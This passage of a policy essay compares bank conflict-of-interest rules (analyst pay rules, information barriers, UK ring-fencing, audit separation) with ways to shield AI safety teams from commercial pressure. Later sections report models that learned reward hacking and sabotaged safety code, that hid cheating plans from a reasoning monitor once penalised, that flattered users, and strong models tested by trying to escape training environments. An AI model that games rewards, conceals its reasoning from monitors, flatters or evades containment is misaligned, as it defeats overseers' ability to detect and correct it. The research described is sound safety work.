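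The American rules did not cover most work by foreign analysts, so that work provides another comparison. Wu, Wilson and Wu (2017), in *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias*, found that optimism fell more in the United States when measured over 180 days, but the results over 90 days were mixed. In 2012 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the research and concluded that the studies generally linked the reforms with better recommendations.

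Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller's *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (2017) compares banks that the settlement covered with banks that it did not. Bias in favour of clients fell substantially at the covered banks but was strong at the others both before and after the settlement.

### Keeping sales staff out of credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Since 2015 an SEC rule has barred an agency from issuing a rating if anyone who helps determine the rating also takes part in sales or marketing, or is influenced by sales considerations. A separate provision bars analysts from owning securities of a borrower they rate.

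In November 2022, S&P Global Ratings agreed to pay $20 million to settle SEC charges under the sales rule. In the summer of 2017, S&P had given a client preliminary feedback on a bundle of home loans that included a calculation error. When the analysts corrected the error, staff who managed the client relationship pressed them to keep to the original figure. The SEC treated these commercial employees as participants in the rating.

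The S&P case concerned pressure, not secret information. The analysts already knew who the client was and what it wanted. The rule let the regulator punish S&P for the messages without having to show that an analyst had given in. A similar rule at an AI developer would make it an offence to ask a safety team to soften a result, even if the team refused.

### Secrecy or pay?

Secrecy can't have contributed much to the improvement among stock analysts, because a company's prospectus lists the banks selling its new shares. Blodget would have known which companies paid Merrill even if the information barrier had been perfect. Chaperones mattered because they made it harder for a banker to ask for a better rating.

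Corwin and colleagues' comparison does not show that the rules on pay and reporting caused the improvement. The banks outside the settlement had been subject since 2002 to industry rules that stopped bankers from supervising analysts and banned pay for particular deals, and their bias persisted. The settling banks had those rules too, along with stricter pay rules, protected budgets, chaperones, outside monitors, published track records, heavy fines and a public scandal. Corwin and colleagues suggest that the settlement gave those banks more to lose from bias. That seems the best explanation, though it doesn't identify which part of the package did so. An AI developer's pay rule is therefore probably not enough unless somebody outside checks it and can punish a breach.

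The pay rules also left gaps. *Inside the “Black Box” of Sell-Side Financial Analysts* (Brown, Call and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 365 analysts, and 44% said that success in generating underwriting business or trading commissions was very important to their pay. The rules allowed rewards for commissions, so some of the 44% were describing lawful pay. The analysts also rated private calls as their most useful direct contact with a company's managers. An analyst who writes a harsh report may lose those calls, and a rule inside the bank cannot prevent that. Outside evaluators such as METR similarly depend on AI developers for access.

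### Keeping launch dates from evaluators

A developer could use an information barrier to keep commercial knowledge from the people who test its models (the evaluators), or to control what happens to their findings. These uses need different rules because the first restricts information going to the evaluators and the second governs information coming from them.

To create an information barrier, the developer would withhold launch dates, sales forecasts and customers' contracts from evaluators. Evaluators would then ask for as much time as a question needs, and would not be tempted to choose questions they could answer before launch. Only a few people outside the evaluation team would know both the test plan and the launch date, and they would speak to evaluators only with a compliance officer present.

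It would be hard to keep evaluators from knowing that a launch is near. OpenAI's policy requires a safety review before a model goes to customers, so evaluators could infer this from a request for that review. They would also notice when colleagues asked for their part of the system card. They could also learn of a launch from the news, since journalists often report launches before they happen.

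Banks can hide a takeover because few people need to know about it. A launch involves much of the company.

### Keeping findings from being held back

Once evaluators have a result, the company may withhold it for commercial reasons. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online forum essay whose writer interviewed current and former staff, lists several. A developer may want to be known as the only safe one, or to be ahead when laws tighten. It may also prefer not to reveal a safety method it has judged too expensive to use, or a problem it has not solved. The writer is confident that developers keep some safety research to themselves, but much less sure why. Other possible reasons are that publishing takes time and that some results would help rivals build stronger models or help criminals.

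Accounts differ on how freely AI companies publish safety research. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company published most of its work on extreme risks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, recalled resistance to several projects that drew attention to such risks. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind managers had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that former researchers described particular caution about papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look worse than its rivals. A senior Anthropic employee told the essay's writer in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, though it did not publish everything.

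The self-driving car industry provides better evidence. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025), whom the essay cites, interviewed people in the industry about why companies rarely share crash data. Interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a private asset that gave their company an edge. Customers and regulators already demand safety from those companies, so demanding more safety from AI developers could make them more secretive.

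A wall around the safety team would make this worse. Bank traders must never use what lenders learn, but engineers should use a safety finding at once in the model they are building. The barrier therefore has to let findings reach engineers while keeping commercial pressure off the safety team. Bank rules for draft research reports are a useful model. FINRA bars bankers from reading a draft, even to check facts. Other employees may check facts in parts of it, but never in the summary or the rating. If anyone then wants to change the rating, the analyst must justify the change in writing and the legal or compliance department must authorise it. The firm keeps the drafts for three years.

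An information barrier could bar sales, marketing and press staff at an AI developer from reading draft safety reports. Security staff could request in writing that a passage be removed, giving their reasons, and an outside reviewer could read both versions. This would have helped when Anthropic redacted METR's assessment and outsiders could not tell how much commercial motives had mattered. It would also help to make a withheld finding public after, say, 90 days unless someone renewed the objection. A developer that abandoned a line of testing could publish a final report explaining why, as banks had to when they stopped covering a company.

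A stock-market listing complicates this. A finding that will delay an important model may be inside information, meaning information that investors would want before trading. If so, employees who know of it cannot lawfully sell their shares, and the company has a legitimate reason to tell as few people as possible. The company would need its own watch list of employees who know of serious findings, so that it could restrict their trading without restricting their conversations with other researchers.

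### Why shares defeat a barrier

Evaluators who own shares in the developer know that bad news about the model may lower the value of those shares, even if an information barrier hides the launch date and how much they could lose.

Owning shares in a developer puts more pressure on an evaluator over findings that would justify stopping a model than over routine delays. Suppose the developer is worth $100 billion and the evaluator owns $3 million of its shares. The three-week delay in the launch case costs $150 million, or 0.15% of the company's value, so the evaluator would lose about $4,500. Few people would risk their reputation to avoid that loss. But a problem that the company cannot fix, and that also makes investors doubt its next model, might take 10% off the share price and cost the evaluator $300,000.

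Owning shares in a company gives someone a reason to oppose releasing a model that would cause a disaster and ruin the company. But this incentive is limited, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, while other people's losses can be far larger. The loss from delaying a release is also sooner and more certain than the loss from a disaster.

Banks have stricter rules on this point than AI developers appear to have. FINRA bars analysts from receiving pre-IPO shares in companies from the sector they cover, and from trading against their own latest recommendation. Some firms forbid analysts to own shares in any company they cover. The settlement let banks link analysts' pay to the results of the whole firm. This was a small concession because one client's fees hardly change the total at a bank with dozens of businesses. At a developer that earns most of its revenue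 from its newest models, the firm's results depend largely on the model under test, so the same concession would defeat the rule's purpose.

Pay rules for evaluators would therefore have to be tighter than those for analysts:

1. Evaluators receive salary and bonuses in cash, with no shares, options or bonuses tied to launches, revenue or the company's value.
2. Those who already own shares sell them on a fixed timetable, or hand them to a trustee who sells them, so that no sale reveals what the owner knows.
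3. People outside product and sales set pay by written criteria, and an outside committee reviews the decisions every year.
4. The rules also cover the evaluators' managers, because a manager with shares can assign the awkward project to someone else.
5. The company may not punish an evaluator for an unwelcome finding, and has to show an outside body its reasons if it dismisses one.

A developer of Anthropic's size could afford to pay evaluators extra cash in place of shares. An extra $1 million a year for each of 100 evaluators would cost less than one day's revenue. Persuading evaluators to accept is harder, since shares in a growing company may come to be worth many times their value on the day of the grant. Hedge Fund Alpha's *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures* discusses how star analysts left the large banks after the 2003 settlement changed how banks could pay them.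 Evaluators could leave for a rival, or move to capability research at the same company and still get shares. Developers would have to adopt the rules together, or a regulator would have to impose them on all.

The quality of evaluators' work is also hard to measure. A bank can compare an analyst's price target with the later price, but if an evaluator warns of a danger and the company holds the model back, nobody learns whether the warning was right. Missed dangers may become obvious after release, but a bonus based on them alone would reward people for objecting to everything. A company could instead hide a known flaw in a model and see who finds it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes such a test at Anthropic, in which three of four teams found the objective that researchers had trained the model to pursue. These tests could supply some of the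 "quantifiable measures" that the settlement demanded for analysts, though a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one.

### The launch case with evaluators who do not know the date

Suppose the developer hides the 1 March launch date from the safety team. On 8 February the team finds the odd behaviour and asks for the six weeks and double the compute that the work needs. If it had known the date, it might have asked for three weeks and described the finding as a minor open question. The executives get a more honest request, but they still know about the date and the $150 million, and they still own shares. If they grant only three weeks, they also reveal the date.

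The team could probably have worked out the launch date anyway. Suppose the company launched its last two models on 10 November and 5 January, eight weeks apart. Adding another eight weeks gives 2 March, which is one day off.

Evaluators who don't know the release date may plan a careful six-week programme and be only halfway through when the model goes on sale. They also cannot warn anyone that they will not finish. If they knew they had three weeks, they could run the most important test first, or propose more compute in place of more time.

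Hiding too much from evaluators would be worse. They need to know who will use a model, which safeguards will surround it, and whether it will answer questions in a chat window or run for hours with access to a company's files and email, because the same odd behaviour is much more dangerous in the second case. The developer can tell them all this and still withhold prices, sales forecasts and the release date, although evaluators who hear that a bank will run the model on its payment systems can guess that a lot of money is at stake.

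A workable version would give the launch date only to a test coordinator with no shares, who would keep the schedule and tell the evaluators only which results are needed first. The company could not launch until the evaluators had stated in writing that they had finished, so that nobody could exploit their ignorance of the date. With that condition, telling them the date would do little harm, provided that they own no shares and nobody with a sales target can decide their pay.

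## Ring-fencing: how the UK separates retail banks

An information barrier leaves a developer as a single company, with the same executives controlling money, staff and chips on both sides. British law requires the country's largest retail banks to go further. Since January 2019, each has had to keep its ordinary banking in a separate company with its own directors and capital, under a regulator that can inspect its accounts. This ring-fence partly closes all four channels at once. Banks have since sought and won exceptions, which suggest how a ring-fence around safety research would fare.

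### What the Commission wanted to protect

Royal Bank of Scotland ran current accounts for millions of British households and also traded bonds and derivatives around the world. When it nearly collapsed in October 2008, the government could not let the trading business fail without cutting those households off from their money, and it eventually put £45.5 billion into the bank. Lenders had expected a rescue, so they had lent to such banks cheaply, which encouraged the banks to take more risk.

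In 2010 the government set up the Independent Commission on Banking under the economist Sir John Vickers. Its final report, in September 2011, recommended ring-fencing retail banking, and Parliament adopted the idea in 2013. *CP10/26* (2026), a paper from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, lists the three services the law protects: accounts that take deposits, the means of withdrawing money or making payments from those accounts, and overdrafts.

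The Commission wanted to protect these services from losses elsewhere in the same group and from shocks in world markets, so that the authorities could let a trading business fail while people's cards kept working. It did not expect a fence to prevent bad mortgage lending, which can happen at a retail bank with no trading business.

The Commission also considered a complete break, under which no group could own both kinds of bank. It decided against this because of the cost, and because a healthy group can support its retail bank in a bad year. The ring-fence therefore allows this support but limits what the group can take out of the retail bank.

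### Who needs a fence, and what stays outside it

The ring-fencing duty first applied to banks with more than £25 billion of deposits from individuals and small businesses. The government raised the threshold to £35 billion in February 2025, according to HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026). Most banks above the threshold are still exempt if their trading assets are less than 10% of their Tier 1 capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. Five groups currently have a ring-fenced bank: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander.

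A ring-fenced bank may take deposits and lend to households and businesses, but it may not trade in investments with its own money. It also may not lend to most other financial institutions, because it could then lose money in the markets where it cannot trade. The law allows some derivatives, which are contracts whose value follows a price such as an exchange rate. For instance, an exporter may want its bank to fix the exchange rate for dollars the exporter will convert next year. The bank may use derivatives only to serve customers or to manage its own risk, and only within limits. HM Treasury's July 2026 consultation paper lists several of these limits, including one that keeps the net market risk from this business below 0.5% of the bank's own funds.

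### How a bank stays independent of the group that owns it

Parliament required the PRA to write rules on a list of subjects, which correspond to the four channels.

At least half of the ring-fenced bank's directors, not counting the chair, must be independent non-executives. The chair must also be independent, and no more than a third of the board may come from the rest of the group. The bank must identify and manage its own risks and have its own pay and staff policies, so that the trading side's bonuses do not become the model for the retail side.

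The ring-fenced bank may lend to its sister companies or buy from them only on arm's-length terms. According to the PRA, this stops the group from draining value out of the bank through unfair prices, makes each service easier to buy elsewhere if the sister company fails, and gives outsiders a clearer view of the bank's finances. The bank can pay dividends to its parent only if it will still have enough capital afterwards, and it must not come to depend on the rest of the group for its income.

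The rules on shared services are the strictest. If a bank's trading arm supplied its computers, buildings and lawyers, the trading arm's collapse could shut down the cash machines. The ring-fenced bank may therefore not regularly receive services, however small, from group companies outside the fence. It may use a service company that the group sets up for the purpose. Its contracts for services connected with deposits must also continue if another group company gets into financial trouble.

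Members of Parliament doubted that banks would respect these rules for long, and a parliamentary commission asked for the fence to be "electrified". In response, the 2013 Act gave regulators a reserve power, which they have not used, to break up a group whose conduct threatens the purpose of its fence.

### Has the fence worked?

No ring-fenced group has failed since 2019, so ring-fencing is untested in the situation it was designed for. Researchers have instead measured its side effects.

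Chavaz and Elliott (2026, first published as a Bank of England working paper in 2020) used the introduction of the rules as a natural experiment. The rules stopped banking groups from using deposits, a cheap source of money, to support their investment banks. The groups then put more of that money into mortgages, which became cheaper for households, and supplied less credit and fewer underwriting services to large companies. The mortgage market also became more concentrated because smaller lenders could not match the large banks' prices, and some of them turned to riskier borrowers.

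The price difference behind these effects also shows how much a banking group could gain by breaching the fence. According to research cited by HM Treasury, retail deposits cost ring-fenced banks about 0.7 percentage points less than wholesale funding between 2010 and 2019. At that rate, a group that could use £50 billion of deposits to fund its trading arm would save about £350 million a year.

The law also required an independent review, which a panel led by Sir Keith Skeoch, a former head of an investment company, completed in March 2022. The panel found that the ring-fence had made the large retail banks more resilient and given supervisors a clearer view of them. It recommended keeping the ring-fence but making it less burdensome and aligning it better with the rules for winding up failed banks. It also thought the regime was too rigid because Parliament had written much of the detail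 into law.

Penn (2026), writing for the law firm A&O Shearman in *UK Ring-fencing Reform*, makes a stronger case for change. He argues that later rules on capital, cash reserves and failing banks have already achieved most of what the ring-fence was meant to do, and that the ring-fence reduces investment in the economy. The ring-fence and the later rules may both have contributed to the banks' resilience, but they arrived within a few years of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Researchers would have the same difficulty with an AI developer that added a ring-fence, an outside evaluator and a new pay rule in the same year.

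### Exceptions under pressure

The UK relaxed its ring-fencing rules fastest during an emergency. On Friday 10 March 2023 the American lender Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and the Bank of England announced that it would put the British subsidiary, SVB UK, into insolvency. SVB UK held about £6.7 billion in deposits, much of it the working cash of technology companies. By Monday morning HSBC's ring-fenced bank had bought it for £1. To allow the purchase, the Treasury used an emergency power to exempt SVB UK from parts of the ring-fencing rules and let HSBC fund it.

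The decision was easy to defend because depositors kept their money and the government did not have to pay for a rescue. But it changed the law for a single buyer over a weekend, with no time to consult anyone who might object. An AI developer that asked for an exemption because a hostile country was about to launch a stronger model would make the same kind of request, with equally little time for consultation.

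Reviews have led to slower changes. In May 2026 HM Treasury proposed a "New Growth Allowance" that would let ring-fenced banks do some business the law now forbids. This business would be limited to 10% of a bank's credit risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. The Treasury estimates that the allowance could release up to £80 billion of finance for British businesses and infrastructure.

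Under the July consultation paper, the new business would count towards the total on which the 10% limit is calculated, so a bank with £90 billion of weighted assets from ordinary lending could add £10 billion, for a total of £100 billion. Regulators would average quarterly figures over 36 months. This prevents a brief fall in lending from putting a bank over the limit, but it also means that one very high quarter may not count as a breach. A bank that used 9% in eleven quarters and 20% in the twelfth would average 9.9%. Banks would have to publish how they used the allowance, by sector, and how many of the clients were based in Britain.

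In July the PRA proposed deleting the rules on shared services because a newer set of rules already requires every large bank to keep its critical services running if part of its group fails. The newer rules allow sharing on certain conditions. For example, a group company that supplies critical services must have access to enough cash to cover two months of its overheads. The PRA also listed absurdities that the old rules had caused. Banks could not share property managers or junior lawyers across the ring-fence.

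Some banks also wanted to move money across the fence more freely by ending the requirement that a ring-fenced bank hold capital against loans to its own trading arm. They argued that smaller competitors face no such limit, that their retail banks hold more cash than they can use, and that cheap funding would steady the trading arm in volatile markets. Other banks warned that depositors could lose confidence in the fence. The Treasury refused because the change would have made the two sides more financially dependent on each other, but it agreed to consult on letting surplus money in closed pension schemes cross the fence.

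The government kept the limit on money and relaxed the limits on activities and services. The limit on money is the rule most directly tied to what the fence protects, and breaches are easy to find in the accounts. The limits on activities were harder to defend because each request to relax them was for a sensible product or a saving that looked harmless on its own.

Part of the reform is a bill that would move much of the detail out of legislation and into PRA rules, which the PRA can waive or modify for a single bank. In July 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment to repeal the whole regime, as Financial Institutions News (2026) reports. The Conservative opposition argued that other rules had superseded the regime, according to Westminster Brief's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). The bill passed the Lords without ending ring-fencing, and MPs gave it a second reading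 on 10 November, according to RUSI's *Same Risk, Different Letterhead* (2026). It was in Commons committee on 27 November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). The Treasury's consultation closed on 8 September and the PRA's on 14 October, and both expect to finish their rules in 2027. Until then the old services rules still apply, and banks cannot use the allowance.

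### A fence around a judgement

Ring-fencing a bank protects deposits, whereas separating a safety team would protect its judgements. The UK has also tried to protect the judgements of auditors at the four largest accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC).

An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of its shareholders, but the company pays the bill. The large audit firms also sell consulting, which has often grown faster than their audit work. An auditor may hesitate to challenge a company that colleagues hope to win as a consulting client, and the firm's leaders may care more about consulting than about audit. When the construction company Carillion collapsed in January 2018, KPMG had audited it for 19 years. The regulator later fined KPMG £21 million over its work there.

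In July 2020 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, published 22 principles for separating audit from the rest of each firm. It asked the firms for plans by that October and gave them until June 2024 to finish. Each firm set up a board, with a majority of independent members, to oversee its audit practice and began to publish separate accounts for the practice, but did not have to split into separate companies. Audit partners' total pay may not persistently exceed what the audit practice earns, so that consulting profits do not subsidise them, and each partner's pay must depend above all on the quality of their audits. When auditors use the firm's tax or valuation experts, the audit practice pays an arm's-length price.

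The firms accepted the principles voluntarily, probably in part because Britain's competition authority had recommended a compulsory split in 2019 and Parliament might have imposed something harsher. Frontier developers might accept a ring-fence for the same reason, but only if the threat of legislation were credible.

The results are encouraging but hard to interpret. In the Council's yearly inspections of a sample of audits, the share at the largest firms that needed no more than limited improvements rose from 67% in 2019/20 to 77% in 2022/23. BDO and Mazars, two large firms that the principles did not cover, scored lower than most of the four in the later inspections. But the Council had also tightened its supervision and fined several firms heavily, and much of the improvement came before the separation was complete. The grades also depend on which audits the inspectors choose.

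EY's experience suggests why the Council stopped short of a full break. In 2022 EY planned to split its worldwide business into an audit firm and a consulting firm. It abandoned the plan in April 2023 after leaders of its American firm objected. One of the main disputes was over which firm would keep the tax experts, because auditors need them to check clients' tax bills and consultants sell their advice. Interpretability researchers would be equally hard to assign at an AI developer, because both the safety team and the people training the next model need them.

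### The bank rules applied to a safety research unit

If a law required each large AI developer to put its safety research in a ring-fenced unit inside the group, most of the UK bank rules would have an equivalent, though some would have to work in the opposite direction.

| Bank rule | Equivalent for a safety unit | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Duty starts at £35 billion of deposits | Duty starts at a set revenue or amount of training compute | Well |
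| No trading with its own money | No work on products | Partly, because the border is blurred |
| Half the directors independent | Half the directors from outside the group, without shares in it | Well |
| Own risk management | Own test plan, which executives cannot edit | Well |
| Own pay policy | Cash pay, set inside the unit | Well |
| Arm's-length terms | Access to models and data as good as the product teams get | Only in reverse |
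| Limits on dividends | Notice to a regulator before chips or staff leave the unit | Well |
| No dependence on group income | Money or compute that the group has already handed over | Badly |
| Services only from a dedicated company | Chips from a service company that supplies both sides | Possible but costly |

The size threshold is the easiest ring-fencing rule to copy. California's 2025 law on frontier AI already places its heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than a set amount of compute. A threshold also spares a start-up of 20 people from having to create a second board. But it needs to be reviewed on a fixed schedule. The British government has promised to review its threshold every three years, and training compute grows much faster than bank deposits.

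**Banned activities.** Safety researchers often have to train the models they study, sometimes to behave badly on purpose, so a ban on training would stop much of their work. The rule for derivatives is a better pattern because it depends on a contract's purpose as well as its type. Under a similar rule, the unit could train any model it needed for an experiment, but it could not sell the model or hand it to a product team. The unit would still have to share methods with other researchers, so the fence would not hold back a technique that made models both safer and more capable. The unit would also face pressure to take on more useful work. The Treasury is now considering replacing its list of permitted derivatives with a general test because the list went out of date, and an AI regulator would face the same choice within months.

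The arm's-length rule would backfire if a regulator applied it unchanged to a safety unit. A bank needs the rule because its group may want to take too much from the retail side. A safety unit needs more from its group than a stranger would get, because its work depends on training records and daily conversations with engineers. The equivalent rule would set a minimum, such as access to the newest version of a model no later than the product team gets it.

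Market prices would make sense only for chips, which cloud companies rent to everyone. Even for chips, the group should not be able to raise the price it charges the unit just before a launch.

A retail bank earns its own income from its customers' loans, so the PRA can reasonably tell it not to depend on the rest of its banking group. An audit practice also has its own fees, because the law requires companies to buy audits. A safety unit has no customers. If it sold its services to the developer, it would depend on the client whose model it tests, as a credit-rating agency depends on the borrowers it rates. It would need something like the endowment or fixed share of compute discussed for Bell Labs, and a regulator to enforce the transfer.

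Services are more promising. The group could move its data centres into a separate company that supplies both the unit and the product teams under contracts that neither side can cancel. The equivalent of the PRA's two months of cash would be a reserve of computing time that the unit could use without asking the group's executives. This would be a major reorganisation, and the contracts with chip suppliers might prohibit it. A contract between the unit and the existing computing department, with a regulator as a party to it, would give most of the benefit with much less disruption.

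### Losses, supervisors and things to count

A bank's ring-fence works when trouble on one side does not reach the other. A ring-fence around a safety unit, like an information barrier around evaluators, would have to block commercial pressure but let findings out and let chips and engineers' help in.

A bigger obstacle is that no American authority has legal powers over frontier developers comparable to the PRA's powers over banks, not even the attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's charity. The PRA can refuse or withdraw a bank's permission to operate, demand its records and approve its senior managers. Its specialists have known the five groups for years, but the banks' requests still took up their time, and the PRA processed four modifications to the shared-services rules alone in three years. Without a supervisor like the PRA, a ring-fence would be a company policy that executives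 could change whenever it became expensive.

A supervisor also needs something to measure. Deposits, capital and loans are in pounds, so the PRA can tell whether £1 billion has moved across the ring-fence. An AI regulator could count chip hours and staff and record when the unit received each version of a model, but it could not measure good judgement. For example, a unit could receive every chip it was legally due and use them all for tests that nobody expected a model to fail.

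The Financial Reporting Council's inspections suggest a partial answer. Its inspectors check whether the evidence in finished audits supports the conclusions and publish the grades, rather than trying to measure how independent an auditor feels. An inspector could do the same with a developer's safety reports, choosing a few each year and rerunning some of the tests. This would be slower and harder than inspecting audits, because standards for testing AI models still change from year to year, whereas auditing standards are over a century old.

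### The launch case inside a ring-fence

Suppose the safety team in the launch case belongs to a ring-fenced unit. By law the unit has 3% of the developer's compute, a reserve equal to a sixth of its yearly supply, and a board on which half the directors are outsiders. After its finding on 8 February, the team again wants double the compute for six weeks.

It can take the chips without an executive's approval, and nobody on the team has shares to worry about. The reserve holds a sixth of a year's normal supply, or almost nine weeks, and doubling the team's compute for six weeks uses six of those. The researchers finish on 22 March with nearly three weeks of reserve left.

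The developer can still launch on 1 March. A ring-fenced bank's directors can refuse to lend to the trading arm, but they cannot order it to stop trading, and a safety unit with the same powers could not stop the product team from releasing the model. It could only ensure that the full results existed three weeks later and that executives who launched early knew the work was unfinished. This would still be useful, because California lawyers who sued the company after an accident would have a dated record of the warning.

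Suppose, as in the earlier variant, that the developer has $500 million of sales a week at stake and a rival plans to launch on 10 March. The developer might want to keep the unit's chips for three weeks to finish its own product in time, and promise to return twice as many in April. If the law measured the unit's 3% as an average over 36 months, as the Treasury proposes to measure the growth allowance, the developer would hardly need permission. Three weeks without any chips would lower the three-year average only from 3% to about 2.94%, and the extra chips in April would more than make up the difference. A guarantee of this kind has to apply every week, because the developer is most likely to break it in the few weeks when the unit most needs its chips.

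## What safety research loses when it is set apart

A ring-fence can guarantee a safety team its chips every week and still make the team worse at its job. To explain the odd behaviour in the launch case, the researchers need to know what went into the model's training, and the engineers who know this are outside the ring-fence. Separation therefore makes sense only if it helps safety more than it hurts. OpenAI and Anthropic both do their safety research inside the company that sells the models, which suggests they think separation would do more harm than good.

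### The developers' reasons

In *OpenAI API* (June 2020), OpenAI announced its first commercial product and explained why it was selling access to its models. It expected the revenue to help pay for research, safety and policy work, and it wanted to learn from customers what goes wrong when people put AI to practical use. It could also cut off anyone who misused a model running on its own machines, which it couldn't do after publishing the model for others to copy. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman argued more generally that people will learn to handle powerful AI through experience with a series of gradually stronger systems, with time to correct mistakes along the way.

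In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that some dangers may appear only in models close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models because they rely on the model to judge or criticise answers. It admitted that this forces a trade-off, since research on large models can also speed up the arrival of dangerous ones. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants the model to have and adds that sales pay for frontier research and give the company more influence over policy and industry norms. Anthropic also conceded there that commercial success creates competitive pressure, and that it must be willing to give up that success if its mission requires it.

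The argument about money is the weakest of these. It shows that somebody has to earn the money, but not that the researchers must work beside those who do. Telephone customers paid for Bell Labs' Research Area, for example, but its scientists did not answer to the people who sold telephone service. The argument about access to the newest models is much stronger.

### Safety work inside a training run

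Much safety research consists of changing how a model learns, which a team can only do if it is close to the training. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) describe an example from Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Claude's training that they knew were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

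One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model went on cheating, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, apparently because training no longer taught it that it was breaking rules. Anthropic said it had begun using the technique to train Claude. Outside researchers would not have had the training tasks and could not have used the remedy in the next model.

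Researchers at OpenAI had made a related discovery earlier that year, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*. They used a weaker model to read a stronger model's written reasoning during training, and caught the stronger model planning to cheat on programming tests. When they penalised it for writing such plans, it kept cheating but stopped writing the plans down. Developers who want to read a model's intentions therefore have to be careful about what they penalise in training, and only the people who run the training can do this.

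In its November 2026 account of its safety process, OpenAI says that it now checks during training how well monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It says it also has teams of its strongest models try to escape the closed-off environments where it trains them. A safety team that received only finished models could not do either.

Insiders also learn about new designs before anyone else. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had raised concerns about possible new architectures (internal designs) that might make models stronger but harder to understand, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR, but not about model architectures, because it thinks the risk of a leak is high. So the people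 best placed to object early to a dangerous design are employees, whom the company can dismiss.

### What developers learn from customers

Some problems appear only when many people use a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened other training signals that kept flattery in check.

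Advocates of integration can point out that OpenAI discovered the model's flattery quickly because it had customers, but some of its expert testers had already felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and its trial with a small group of users had gone well, so it launched the model, a decision it later called wrong. The testers were close enough to notice the problem but had no authority to stop the release.

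Deliberate misuse also shows up in customer data. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It found them by investigating suspicious activity on its service. An independent laboratory with no customers would have had no such activity to investigate.

Still, separate units can share data more easily than staff. A developer could give a separate safety unit the same usage records its product team sees, with customers' names removed. Outside researchers currently lack such data because companies choose not to share it, but a regulator could require them to. The need for data from real use is therefore a reason for somebody to sell the model, but a weaker reason for the safety team to work in the same department as the people who sell it.

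### OpenAI brings its safety teams closer

Two developers reorganised their safety work in the summer of 2026, in opposite directions.

In early July Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, announced that he was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over his job under Glaese, according to Wired's Maxwell Zeff. Chen wrote in a memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them after much shorter cycles, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Wired that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

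Chen gave the integration argument as his reason, but he also admitted that faster releases had made safety work harder to manage. He proposed helping the safety teams keep up with the release schedule, and the parts of his memo that Wired quoted did not propose slowing it.

Critics of the reorganisation worry about who now hears safety objections. The newsletter writer aidatumpoint points out in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* that the safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen. A warning about a model therefore has to pass through the people responsible for building it. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the reorganisation was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

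Then in August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain those risks. The newspaper said the company had described the change as streamlining before its stock-market listing. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself all reported to Jain.

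The report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team and the company's denial overlap more than the headlines suggest. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that nobody disputes the division of work by subject among senior staff, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. She adds that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) includes an apology for repeating the original claim and reports only one change, the removal of Dylan Scandinaro as the team's head. Either version raises the question of who combines the separate findings. Constantin's original article expressed the fear that no single team now has the whole picture. A model might pose a tolerable risk in biology and in hacking when each is assessed alone, yet be dangerous in the hands of someone who needs both.

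Other departures made the critics more suspicious. In February, OpenAI had already disbanded a seven-person team that promoted the company's mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and left in July. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that ethics head Chloé Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left.

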